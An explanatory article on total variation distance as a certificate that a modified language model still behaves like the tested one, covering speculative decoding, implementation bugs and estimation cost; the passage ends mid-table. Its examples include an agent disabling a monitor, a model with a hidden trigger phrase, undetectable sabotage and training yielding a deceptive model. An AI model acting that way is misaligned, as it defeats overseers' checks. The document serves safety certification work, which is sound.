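# Total variation bounds between two language models as guarantees over every behavior

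## What a total variation bound says about a model's behavior

The total variation (TV) distance between two language models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An event is any set of possible outputs, such as all replies in French or all transcripts in which an agent disables a monitor. TV ranges from 0, when the models have identical output distributions, to 1, when they have no possible outputs in common.

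The practical use of such a bound is to check changes to a model. After testing a language model, companies fine-tune it on new data, round its weights to fewer bits to save memory, or move it to faster serving software, and then claim that it behaves as before. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also lists unintended causes of change, such as the choice of graphics processor or the way a server groups requests into batches. The usual check is to compare the two versions' benchmark scores. But Price and colleagues note that two models can get similar scores while their outputs differ a good deal. A benchmark also covers only what its makers thought to test.

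A bound on TV alone would settle the claim. The reference model P is the tested, trusted model, and the modified model Q is the model that results from the change. If the TV distance between P and Q is at most 0.001, then the probability of any behavior, tested or untested, is at most 0.001 higher under Q than under P.

### From next tokens to whole trajectories

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it returns a next-token distribution: a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A trajectory is one complete output of this loop, and its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

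$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} are the tokens before it. If the tokens in a three-token reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole reply has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) likewise uses repeated next-token prediction to give each model a distribution over sequences of T tokens, and defines the distance between two models as the TV between their distributions.

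The sampling settings count as part of the model here. Sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens gives a different distribution than sampling from the 30 most likely, even with the same weights. When a model acts as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a command line, the trajectory also includes its tool calls and their results. The environment produces the results, but the comparison still works as long as the environment responds to both models the same way after the same history.

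### Two formulas for the same number

The definition has two standard forms:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

A ranges over all events on the left, while y ranges over all individual outputs on the right. The two sides aren't obviously equal, so consider a made-up agent that has to free some disk space, with only three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | P | Q | Q − P |
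|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Declines the task | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Disables the monitor | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.03 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03)/2 = 0.05. The other formula takes the largest gap over all events, and three outcomes make eight events. The empty event and the event "anything happens" each have a gap of zero. The single outcomes have gaps of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, and the event that an outcome doesn't happen has the same gap as the outcome. The largest gap is therefore also 0.05, for both "completes the task" and "declines or disables".

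Both columns add up to 1, so the outcomes that are more likely under Q gain exactly as much probability as the others lose. The event with the largest gap consists of all the outcomes that gain probability, and its gap is their total gain. The sum of absolute differences counts both the gain and the equal loss, so the total variation distance is half that sum.

Nobody can write this sum out for a real model. The Qwen models have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, according to Price and colleagues, so there are more than 10^51 possible ten-token replies. Instead, we have to prove something about the sum or estimate it from samples.

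### Pairing the outputs

In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) use another form of the definition, in which TV is 1 minus the overlap. To get the overlap, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and add them up. In the example, the overlap is 0.85 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.95.

The overlap can be used to build a coupling of P and Q, a procedure that draws an output for each model at the same time while keeping each model's own probabilities unchanged. With probability 0.95, it draws a single outcome from the overlap and gives it to both. In the remaining 0.05 of cases, it gives P "completes the task" and gives Q one of the outcomes that Q favors, "declines" 40% of the time and "disables" 60% of the time. P still completes the task with probability 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90, and the two outputs differ with probability only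 0.05. No coupling can make them differ less often, because if Q is 0.05 more likely than P to produce an outcome in some set, then with probability at least 0.05 Q's output must be in that set while P's is not.

So a TV of 0.01 means that one can pair the outputs of the two models so that they are identical, token for token, 99 times in 100. Price and colleagues also give a version for a detective. Someone flips a fair coin to choose a model and shows one output from it. The best possible guesser names the wrong model with probability (1 − TV)/2. At a TV of 0.05 that means a right answer 52.5% of the time, hardly better than the coin. (A guesser who sees many outputs does better.)

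### Harms that happen downstream

Most of what people fear from a model happens after it has produced its text, when a program runs the code or a user follows the advice. A TV bound covers these consequences too, because processing the outputs cannot increase TV. Under the coupling, the two models' outputs are identical with probability 1 − TV, so feeding both into the same process, with the same random choices, gives identical results at least that often.

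In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) uses this property to build a certificate for workflows in which an AI system writes code and other programs check, repair and commit it. The certificate is for someone who wants to replace one prompt, model or tool with another. For every final event that the chosen observer can distinguish, the change in probability is at most the distance at the start plus a measured defect for each later step. A step's defect is the most by which it can treat equivalent inputs differently. Priami applied the theory to a toy sorting task with six programs and 121 inputs, and found no violations in 20,000 randomized trials on small artificial workflows. These tests check the algebra but are not evidence that real models have small defects.

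The property also covers judgments about outputs. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, prove that the average of any score between −1 and 1 changes by at most twice the TV, and note that the score can be a safety verdict from a classifier or a person. For a score between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most the TV.

The bound applies only if the downstream process is the same for both models. This condition fails if an attacker learns that Q has replaced P and changes tactics, or if a company gives Q more permissions because Q is cheaper to run.

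### Why this is the right certificate in principle

A certificate here is an upper bound, proved or statistically justified, on how far behavior can have changed. Most ways of getting one start with a list of bad behaviors and a classifier that recognizes them. The list leaves out any behavior that nobody thought of, and the classifier makes mistakes, perhaps most of all on transcripts that a capable model wrote. A TV bound needs no list or classifier because it applies to every set of trajectories. This includes the set in which the agent sabotages the experiment in a way that no reviewer would notice, even though nobody can say which trajectories are in it.

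No number smaller than the TV bounds the gap for every event, because by definition some event has a gap equal to the TV. That event, the set of all texts that Q favors, may have no human meaning, and one might want to ignore it. Priami's framework allows this by having an observer group outputs into classes and measure distance only between the classes, which can make the number much smaller. But somebody must choose the classes in advance, so the guarantee again depends on a list of behaviors. In the sorting task, for example, an observer who looks only at the returned list can treat two programs as equal even when one of them also overwrites the user's original data.

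### The bound is additive

A TV bound of δ gives Q(A) ≤ P(A) + δ for every event A. Because this bound is additive, it is a poor one for rare catastrophes.

Suppose P takes some catastrophic action once in 10^9 tasks, and someone certifies that the TV between P and Q is at most 10^-3. Then Q could take that action with probability as high as 0.001000001, or about once in 1,000 tasks. This millionfold increase is possible because a model that takes the catastrophic action on a random one in 1,000 tasks, and otherwise behaves exactly like P, is within 10^-3 of P.

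The possible increase in catastrophes grows with the number of tasks. If the bound δ holds on each of N tasks, the expected number of catastrophes under Q is at most N·P(A) + N·δ. Over a million tasks, the expected number is 0.001 under P but could be about 1,000 under Q. Keeping the possible increase below one expected catastrophe would require δ to be under 10^-6. Guaranteeing that Q's rate is at most double P's would require δ to be no larger than P(A), which is 10^-9.

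A multiplicative bound has the form Q(A) ≤ c·P(A) for every event A. With c = 2, an event of probability 10^-9 can rise to at most 2 × 10^-9, and an event that is impossible under P stays impossible under Q. A multiplicative bound implies an additive one, since Q(A) − P(A) is then at most 1 − 1/c. No TV bound between 0 and 1 implies a multiplicative bound; the model that fails once in 1,000 tasks is a counterexample. For common behaviors, the multiplicative bound can be looser than a TV bound. For example, c = 2 allows a behavior to go from appearing in half of all replies to appearing in all of them, which a TV bound of 10^-3 rules out. Some samplers cap the ratio of the two models' probabilities to get a multiplicative bound.

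### A large distance proves nothing

A small TV is enough to show that not much has changed, but a model can be safe without it. If Q opens every reply with "Certainly" and P never does, their TV is 1, yet the two could be equally harmless.

Improving a model also increases its distance from the original. Alfarra and colleagues pair a language model with a guard model, which checks each reply and replaces any it classifies as unsafe with a fixed refusal. Suppose that on some prompt the guard replaces 30% of replies, and that the unguarded model never produces that refusal. The TV between the guarded and unguarded systems on that prompt is then exactly 0.3. The distance grows as the guard catches a larger share of the dangerous replies.

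The certificate is also relative to P. Priami warns that a replacement close to the original "may reproduce its errors". If P lies to its users in one conversation out of ten, a Q with a TV of zero from P does too. Any confidence in Q has to come from tests of P, and the bound only limits how much those results can differ for Q.

### Adding up over tokens

A developer can directly compare the two models' next-token distributions by giving both the same text. A short argument, which swaps the models one position at a time, extends this comparison to whole trajectories.

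Let H_k be a hybrid that writes the first k tokens with P and all later tokens with Q. Then H_0 is Q, and H_T is P. The neighbors H_{k−1} and H_k both use P for the first k − 1 tokens. At position k one uses Q and the other uses P, and after that both continue with Q. The continuation is a process they share, so it cannot add any distance. The two hybrids are therefore no further apart than the next-token TV at position k, averaged over the texts that P writes up to there. Going from Q to P takes T such swaps, and the distance of the whole journey is at most the sum of the steps:

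$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t}),\, Q(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Ji and colleagues prove this inequality so they can use it to train text generators. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) swaps one token step at a time in the same way. It gets a distance of at most nε over n tokens for a generator that has to match a given pattern.

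Summing next-token TVs gives a weak bound for long trajectories. If a trajectory has 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, and the average next-token TV is 10^-4 at each position, the sum is 1. Every TV is at most 1, so the bound carries no information. If the next-token TV is at most 10^-4 after every possible text, and not only on average, the coupling gives a slightly better bound. The paired outputs then agree on all 10,000 tokens with probability at least 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, so the TV over the whole trajectory is at most about 0.63. This bound can't be improved in general, because Q reaches it if, at each step, it has a 10^-4 chance of emitting a token that P never uses and otherwise samples from P. For the sum to guarantee a TV of at most 10^-3 over the whole trajectory, the average next-token TV would have to be at most 10^-7.

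Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have the same problem, because the copy of the model that generates the practice answers differs slightly from the copy they update. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with answers of 4,096 tokens and a worst next-token TV of 0.005. At that rate, the sum of the next-token TVs reaches 1 after 200 tokens. The classical bound on the error in the predicted reward grows with the square of the length, and in this example it is 839, even though the reward cannot exceed 1.

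The true distance can be far below the sum, and bounds from KL divergence, another measure of difference, can grow more slowly with length. But TV cannot shrink as outputs get longer. Cutting a reply off after 100 tokens is a form of processing, so the TV over the first 100 tokens is at most the TV over the first 500. For most pairs of models that differ at all, we should expect TV to gradually approach 1 as length increases, which is called saturation. Price and colleagues measured growth of this kind between two serving engines.

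The guarantee also depends on whether the next-token figure is an average or a maximum. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives one bound from the largest next-token TV after any text and another from the average along the texts a model writes, and finds the average form tighter for long responses. But Li and colleagues prove, for KL divergence, that a small average puts no limit on the divergence in the worst context. Their example is a pair of models that agree everywhere except after one text, where they differ by a fixed amount. As that text gets rarer, the average goes to zero but the difference after the text stays the same. The same example works for TV.

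### One prompt, the average prompt, the worst prompt

Everything so far holds for a fixed prompt x, but the distance can be tiny for one prompt and large for another. So a claim about "the TV between two models" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. It could mean the TV at a single prompt, the average over some distribution of prompts, or the TV at the worst prompt anyone could write.

The TV at a typical prompt, the average TV, and the TV at the worst prompt can differ greatly when a model has a trigger, an input feature that switches on behavior the model does not otherwise show. Suppose Q is identical to P except on prompts that contain a certain phrase, where Q gives only outputs that P never gives, and suppose one prompt in a million contains the phrase. Then the TV is 0 at nearly every prompt, 10^-6 on average, and 1 at the worst prompt.

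The average TV over prompts equals the TV between the two models' joint distributions over prompt and output, so it bounds the change in the probability of any event when the prompt is drawn at random. The same bound may not hold on a subset of the prompts. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on certifying rule changes that an AI system proposes, shows that an overall error of ε can become ε/w after conditioning on an event of probability w. If ε and w are both 10^-6, the conditional error can be 1, as it is for the triggered model. An attacker who knows the trigger phrase will choose prompts that contain it instead of drawing them at random.

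Most certification work guarantees only average behavior, because there are too many possible prompts to test exhaustively. For this reason, *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, states its specifications over a distribution of prompts. A specification might require that replies to a certain family of harm-eliciting prompts be safe with probability at least 0.99. Lumos then samples prompts, counts the successes and computes a confidence interval. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that oversee the safety of other models' replies, explicitly states the required assumption that the certification sample and the later deployment come from the same distribution. That distribution may include adversarial prompts, but only of the kind the certifiers sampled.

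If the distribution of real prompts is within η of the certified one in TV, the average TV rises by at most η, because the TV at each prompt is between 0 and 1. An η of 0.1 seems modest for a product whose users change from month to month, but it weakens a guaranteed average of 10^-6 to 0.100001. Alfarra and colleagues use the average TV as a training objective on prompts from one dataset, then test the result on adversarial prompts from another. Those tests are informative, but a small average TV in training guarantees nothing about their results.

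Only the worst-prompt figure holds against an attacker who chooses the input. A finite sample of prompts cannot establish it, since any prompt left out might be the trigger, but a proof can. If someone shows from the way Q is built that its next-token distribution is within ε of P's after every possible text, then the TV is at most Tε at every prompt.

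## Speculative decoding, where the distance is proved to be zero

Speculative decoding generates text from a language model faster without changing the distribution of its outputs. The reference model P is the large model run in the ordinary way, and Q is the same model run with speculative decoding. A short proof shows that the TV distance between them is exactly zero. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) used the method to make the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL run two to three times faster.

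The speedup is possible because a language model can check text faster than it can write it. Writing ten tokens takes ten runs of the model, since each run needs the token the previous run produced. But given ten candidate tokens, a single run returns the next-token distributions at all ten positions. That run often takes barely longer than a run for one token, because fetching the weights from memory takes most of the time. So a small, fast model can propose several tokens, and the large model can check them in one run. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 38-token sentence took 9 runs of the large model.

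### One round of the algorithm

Call the cheap model the draft model, D. One round with four drafts goes as follows.

1. D writes four tokens in the ordinary way, and the program keeps D's probabilities at each position.
2. P runs once on the text plus the four drafts. This gives P's next-token distribution at each drafted position and at the position after them.
3. The program goes through the drafts from left to right and accepts each draft x with probability min(1, P(x)/D(x)).
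4. At the first rejection, it discards that draft and all later ones. It draws a replacement from the normalized positive part of P − D: for every token, take P(x) − D(x) if that is positive and 0 otherwise, then rescale so that the numbers add up to 1.
5. If it accepts all four drafts, it draws a fifth token from P.

Each round produces at least one token, so even a terrible draft model never makes P run more often than it would alone.

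Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and D = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Token | P | D | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5/6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "maybe" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

D proposes "yes" too often, so the program accepts it only five times in six. It always accepts the other two tokens. The overall acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The positive part of P − D is 0.1 for "maybe" and zero elsewhere, so the replacement is always "maybe". This adds the missing 0.1 to the probability of "maybe", so the output follows P.

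Drawing the replacement from P itself would give the wrong distribution. The output would be "yes" with probability 0.55, "no" with 0.33 and "maybe" with 0.12, at a TV of 0.08 from P.

### The proof

The same thing works for any P and D. A token x can reach the output in two ways. One is that D proposes it and the program accepts it, which has probability

$$D(x)\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{P(x)}{D(x)}\right) = \min(P(x),D(x))$$

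Adding this up over all tokens gives the overlap of P and D, which is 1 − TV(D,P). A rejection therefore has probability TV(D,P).

The other way is that the program rejects a draft and then draws x as the replacement. The positive part of P − D also adds up to TV(D,P), so rescaling it means dividing by TV(D,P). The probability of a rejection is the same number, and the two cancel:

$$\Pr(\text{output}=x) = \min(P(x),D(x)) + \mathrm{TV}(D,P)\cdot\frac{\max(0,\,P(x)-D(x))}{\mathrm{TV}(D,P)} = P(x)$$

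To see the last step, note that if P(x) is at least D(x), the two terms are D(x) and P(x) − D(x). Otherwise they are P(x) and 0. (If D equals P, the program never rejects anything and the second term disappears.)

The one-token argument extends to whole sequences. D drafts several tokens before the program checks any of them, and the program keeps a later draft only if it has accepted all the earlier ones. This selection doesn't bias the later drafts, because the program makes each decision with fresh randomness independent of the drafts. Given the text accepted so far, the next draft is still an ordinary sample from D, so the one-token argument applies to it. Every output token therefore follows P's next-token distribution given the tokens before it, and the product of these distributions is P's distribution over trajectories.

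*AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument in full, verified by the proof checker Lean. The proof also allows for a given token falling at any position within a round. That position depends only on the lengths of the earlier rounds, and the conclusion is the same for all possible lengths.

The TV between the fast and ordinary procedures is thus zero for trajectories of any length. It does not saturate, because there is no per-token error to accumulate.

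### The acceptance rate measures a distance

The proof also gives the acceptance rate, 1 − TV(D,P). In the example, the TV between draft and target is 0.1, so the rate is 0.9. As De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling*, the accept-or-redraw step is a coupling of D and P in which the draft and the output differ as rarely as possible, so no exact rule can keep a single draft more often.

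The rejection rate therefore estimates the average next-token TV between the two models. For English-to-German translation with T5-XXL, Leviathan and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 0.62 with a 77-million-parameter draft model, which corresponds to a TV of 0.38. With a bigram table, which guesses each token from the one before it, the acceptance rate was 0.19. The output follows P exactly with either draft, even though both drafts are far from P.

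The distance from D to P affects only speed. If the program accepts each draft with probability α, independently of the others, a round of γ drafts yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens on average. With α = 0.9 and four drafts, that is about 4.1 tokens per run of P. Some developers therefore train the draft model to reduce TV directly. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) uses a training objective that gradually turns into TV. It reports that when an existing draft model is fine-tuned this way, the program accepts 9.8% more drafts in a row than after standard training.

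D can be a compressed copy of P. The rejection rate then shows how much the compression changed the next-token distributions, and the original model corrects every change. But the original has to keep running to do this, so the proof doesn't certify the compressed copy on its own.

### A certificate without tests

The guarantee follows from a derivation, so it can be established without sampling any outputs. It holds for every event at every prompt, including prompts with a trigger that no tester would find. It is also a multiplicative bound with c = 1, so if P takes a catastrophic action once in 10^9 tasks, the fast version does so at the same rate.

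It also holds for every draft model. If D were badly trained, or an attacker had tampered with it, the worst result would be a slow system. However, the program must use the actual probabilities with which D drew its tokens. Suppose that in the example D always proposes "yes" but reports a probability of 0.5 for it. The program would then accept every proposal, so the output would always be "yes". This matters for prompt lookup, a common method that proposes text copied from earlier in the conversation instead of using a draft model. The earlier text fully determines the proposed token x, so D(x) is 1 and the program must accept x with probability P(x).

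The proof assumes exact arithmetic, a correct implementation of the algorithm, and an acceptance rule that has not been relaxed. Researchers documented departures from all three assumptions in 2025 and 2026.

### Faulty code

*Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that apply the method to several texts at once. Each text accepts a different number of drafts per round, so the position counters and stored intermediate results easily become misaligned. Two published implementations, BSP and DSD, produced garbage despite their competitive reported speeds. BSP continued "The weather today is" with "not not not". DSD also drew the extra token at the end of a round from the draft model instead of from P. A standard score based on word overlap with a reference text did not reveal the faulty output.

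Other faults are harder to notice. Most engines let users attach logits processors, small programs that change token scores before sampling, for example to ban certain words. The target P is then the distribution after these changes. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found two engines that gave processors the wrong information. In llama-cpp-python, processors read drafts that the engine had not yet verified. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, processors with a memory kept updates from drafts that the library later rejected.

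The effects can be large. On a tiny random model, Ding and colleagues attached a processor that forbids certain tokens at certain positions. llama-cpp-python emitted a forbidden token in 23,335 of 200,000 replies with speculation on, and in none with speculation off, so an event that was impossible under P happened about 12% of the time. They also tested a small trained model in Transformers with guidance, a built-in processor that steers the output. At one prompt, the first token fell in a fixed set in 80% of ordinary replies and 14% of speculative ones, which implies a TV of at least 0.60 at that prompt, with 95% confidence. They had picked the prompt and the set after a pilot run, so this result is evidence of how bad the fault can get, but not of how often it occurs. Without processors, they detected no difference between speculative and ordinary sampling in llama-cpp-python or in version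 5.17.0 of Transformers, but in the older version 5.12.0, 623 of 200,000 speculative replies ran past the length limit.

An older release of vLLM, a widely used serving engine, ignored lists of allowed and banned words when it verified drafts. A company might rely on these lists to block harmful output. According to Ding and colleagues, a newer release either fixes these faults or does not allow the lists to be used with speculative decoding.

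The proof also requires the random draws to be independent. In vLLM's legacy engine, speculative decoding raised the probability of one two-token output from 0.024 to 0.069, but only when the user had set a random seed. The likely cause is that the seeded draws were not independent.

Exactness also helps find such bugs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) includes speculative decoding as a control that should show no effect on quality. During development, this control exposed two defects in the study's code.

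### Rounding

Because computers round numbers, P's probabilities differ slightly when it checks several tokens in one run instead of processing them one at a time. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, measured the effect on Orthrus, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that drafts and checks its own text. For 1,190 prompts, they compared its replies of up to 128 tokens with the ordinary model's, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 45% of replies were identical. In FP16, another 16-bit format with finer rounding, 87% were, and in 32-bit arithmetic all were.

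A model with greedy decoding always gives the same reply to a prompt, so the TV at each prompt is either 0 or 1. The BF16 result therefore means an average TV of 0.55 over these prompts, although it should provably be zero for this algorithm. Yet Koziev and colleagues found no systematic loss of quality on benchmark tasks. Greedy decoding exaggerates the problem, because a tiny rounding error can flip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, after which the texts diverge. With random sampling, the same error would only shift the two probabilities slightly.

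This makes it hard to test whether an implementation is correct. *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that requiring identical outputs rejects correct systems, and that faulty systems can still pass a test of task accuracy. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compares token frequencies, using about 9,200 tokens from each procedure, and finds no detectable difference. That is good evidence against a gross bug, but a sample of this size cannot reveal a bug that appears once in a million replies. To rule out such rare bugs, we rely on the proof and on someone having read the code correctly.

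### Relaxed acceptance rules

Some systems give up exactness to accept more drafts and run faster. Leviathan and colleagues describe a rule with a lenience parameter l between 0 and 1, which accepts a draft with probability min(1, P(x)/(l·D(x))). With l = 0.5 in the three-token example, the program accepts every draft, so the output follows D, which has a TV of 0.1 from P.

Any method that accepts more drafts than exact speculative decoding must move its output away from P. If a program rejects drafts with probability r, its output is within TV r of D, so its TV from P is at least TV(D,P) − r. (*DIVERSED* (2026) cites a theorem by Yin and colleagues on the same trade-off.) With T5-XXL and the 77-million-parameter draft model, setting l to 0.1 raised the acceptance rate from 0.62 to 0.84 and the speedup from 2.5 to 5 times. By this inequality, the average next-token TV from P was at least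 0.38 − 0.16 = 0.22.

Lenience still keeps each token's probability at or below P(x)/l, so extremely rare tokens stay extremely rare, as Leviathan and colleagues note. But the factor of 1/l applies at every token, so with l = 0.5 the probability of a 100-token sequence can rise by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Lenience can also reduce a token's probability to zero. Suppose P refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and otherwise starts with "Sure", while D always starts with "Sure". With l = 0.1, the program accepts "Sure" every time, so it never refuses.

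*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) distinguishes rules that relax the target distribution, as lenience does, from rules that accept any token in some set. A common rule of the second type is typical acceptance, from a system called Medusa. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) gives its condition for accepting x as

$$P(x) > \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\, e^{-H(P)}\right)$$

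where H(P) is the entropy of P's next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. D(x) does not appear in this condition. A token just above the threshold gets through whenever D proposes it, however often that is.

The evidence that relaxed rules do little harm comes mostly from short texts. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) reviews the papers behind several of these rules and finds that those reporting a maximum output length set it at a few hundred tokens. An agent's trajectory can be many times longer, so far more error can accumulate.

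### Through a training run

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, called rollouts, and the trainer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the rollouts takes most of the time. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, speeds up this step with exact speculative decoding and reports training up to 1.8 times faster. The weights of P change throughout training while the draft component stays fixed. This can lower the acceptance rate, but the rollouts still follow the current P's distribution.

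We can treat the whole training run as a process that turns rollouts into final weights. Processing cannot increase TV, so if the rollouts have exactly the same distribution as in ordinary training, the final models do too. If ordinary training has a 1% chance of producing a model that deceives its developers, then training with exact speculative decoding also has a 1% chance. The particular model produced will usually differ, just as it would with a different random seed.

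Now suppose that each rollout is off by at most δ in TV, whatever happened earlier in training. Run the ordinary and the modified training side by side, with the same random choices everywhere else, and couple each pair of rollouts so that they differ as rarely as possible. As long as all rollouts so far have been identical, both runs have the same weights, and the next pair differs with probability at most δ. Over N rollouts, the probability that any pair differs is at most Nδ. If none do, the final models are identical. Therefore

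$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{final models}) \le N\delta$$

A run with 10^7 rollouts needs a δ well below 10^-7, since at 10^-7 the bound is 1. To guarantee that the chance of any given bad outcome changes by at most one percentage point, δ must be at most 10^-9. If each rollout has 10,000 tokens, the token-by-token bound then requires an average next-token TV of at most 10^-13. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is far too coarse for this, with a relative rounding error that can be as large as 6 × 10^-8. Although the true effect of rounding on the final model may well be negligible, this bound cannot be used to prove that it is.

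The argument also assumes that generation speed does not affect training. In asynchronous training, which Li, Jiang and colleagues used, the model keeps generating rollouts while the trainer updates the weights. Faster generation changes which version of the weights produces each rollout, so the distribution over final models can shift even though each rollout is an exact sample from the weights that produced it.

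### The mismatch between rollout engine and trainer

Exact speculative decoding reproduces the distribution P that the rollout engine computes. The trainer usually runs different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Speculative decoding does not change this mismatch, and Ding and colleagues state that they do not claim the engine's distribution equals the trainer's.

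The mismatch is large by the standard of the Nδ bound. Even with an average next-token TV of 10^-5, δ can be about 0.04 for a 4,096-token answer, and the bound then reaches 1 after 25 rollouts. The worst-case figure in the earlier example from Li, Liu and colleagues was 500 times higher.

Trainers can partly correct for this. TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, weights each rollout by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's recorded probability, so a rollout that the engine produces half as often as it should counts double. This makes the average update right, at least if the trainer doesn't cap the ratio. It does not restore the distribution over final models, because seeing a rollout half as often with double the weight still leads to different training runs. The correction also depends on the recorded probabilities, which can be wrong even when the text is sampled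 correctly.

Average reward can miss these problems. Ding and colleagues assigned an arbitrary fixed reward to each output of their tiny models and compared the averages with and without speculation. For the minimum-length processor in llama-cpp-python, the probability of one event shifted by at least 15 percentage points, but they could not distinguish the change in average reward from zero.

### Why other changes to training have no such proof

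Speculative decoding is a special case because the program has both P(x) and D(x) at every token and can correct the difference immediately. The effect of a new dataset, reward or learning rate can't be corrected this way, because it changes how training turns rollouts into weights, and nobody can compute the probability that the old recipe would have produced the new model. Sadalski and colleagues, who proved eight published speculative decoders exact, say they cannot build similar proofs about training dynamics, which depend on poorly understood statistics of the data.

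Such a proof would often be impossible anyway. A slightly different learning rate can change almost every weight, so the two distributions over final weights may have a TV of 1 even if the resulting models behave almost identically. Most changes to training are also meant to change behavior. Using the newly trained model as the draft and the old one as the target would bring the TV back to zero, but only by undoing those intended changes.

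## The same weights on two inference engines

An inference engine is a program that runs a language model's weights and returns text. Moving a model from one engine to another leaves its weights unchanged, and in theory both engines compute the same probabilities. But they round differently, and no proof like the one for speculative decoding limits how much this changes the output. Anyone who can see both engines' next-token probabilities can measure the effect. Price and colleagues worked out how many queries this takes, then compared two engines, vLLM and SGLang, each running Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. For stories of 500 tokens, the TV between the engines was 0.586.

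### Estimating the distance from trajectories

The method works for one fixed prompt and uses another formula for TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right]$$

Here y is a whole trajectory drawn from P. Multiplying its score by P(y) gives P(y) − Q(y) when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the total drop in probability across the outputs that are less likely under Q. In the earlier example of the agent that frees disk space, P completes the task with probability 0.90 and Q with 0.85. A completed task scores 1 − 0.85/0.90, or about 0.056. Declining the task and disabling the monitor are both more likely under Q, so they score 0. The average is 0.90 × 0.056 ≈ 0.05, the same TV as before.

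We can estimate TV by sampling trajectories from P and multiplying the next-token probabilities along each one to get its probability under both models, P(x) and Q(x). Each trajectory's score is max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)), and the average score estimates TV. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, regardless of trajectory length or vocabulary size, about 1.84/ε² trajectories are enough to get within ε of the true TV with 95% confidence. That is 738 trajectories for an error of 0.05 and about 18,400 for an error of 0.01.

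Guarantees about rare catastrophes require far more precision. For a precision of 10^-9, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^18 trajectories, and even two nearly identical models require billions.

Drawing a new prompt for each trajectory takes the same amount of compute and gives the average TV over prompts, but not the TV at the worst prompt.

A trajectory of n tokens takes about n queries to each model, so the total is of order n/ε². Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses a pair of models whose outputs fall into many blocks. Inside a block, both models follow the same hidden path and can differ only at its last token. It takes about n queries to find the end of a path and learn whether the models differ there. The TV is the share of blocks in which they differ, and estimating that share to within ε requires checking about 1/ε²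 blocks.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Many commercial services don't show next-token probabilities. An auditor who can submit any text but gets back only one sampled token has to estimate each probability by repeating the query. The errors compound over the n tokens of a trajectory, so longer trajectories require more accurate estimates at each position. If K tokens are possible at each step, the auditor needs about nK draws at each of the n positions.

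Price and colleagues reduce the total to order n²K/ε², ignoring logarithms. They use multilevel Monte Carlo, which scores most trajectories roughly and corrects the average with a few scored precisely. Without it, the total grows with 1/ε⁴. They also prove that any method needs at least order nK/ε², again ignoring logarithms, so a factor of n between the two bounds remains unresolved.

The table compares the orders for n = 500, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the middle row, the probabilities are visible but fluctuate between queries by a relative amount σ = 0.019.

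| What the auditor sees | Order of queries | In the example |
|---|---|---|
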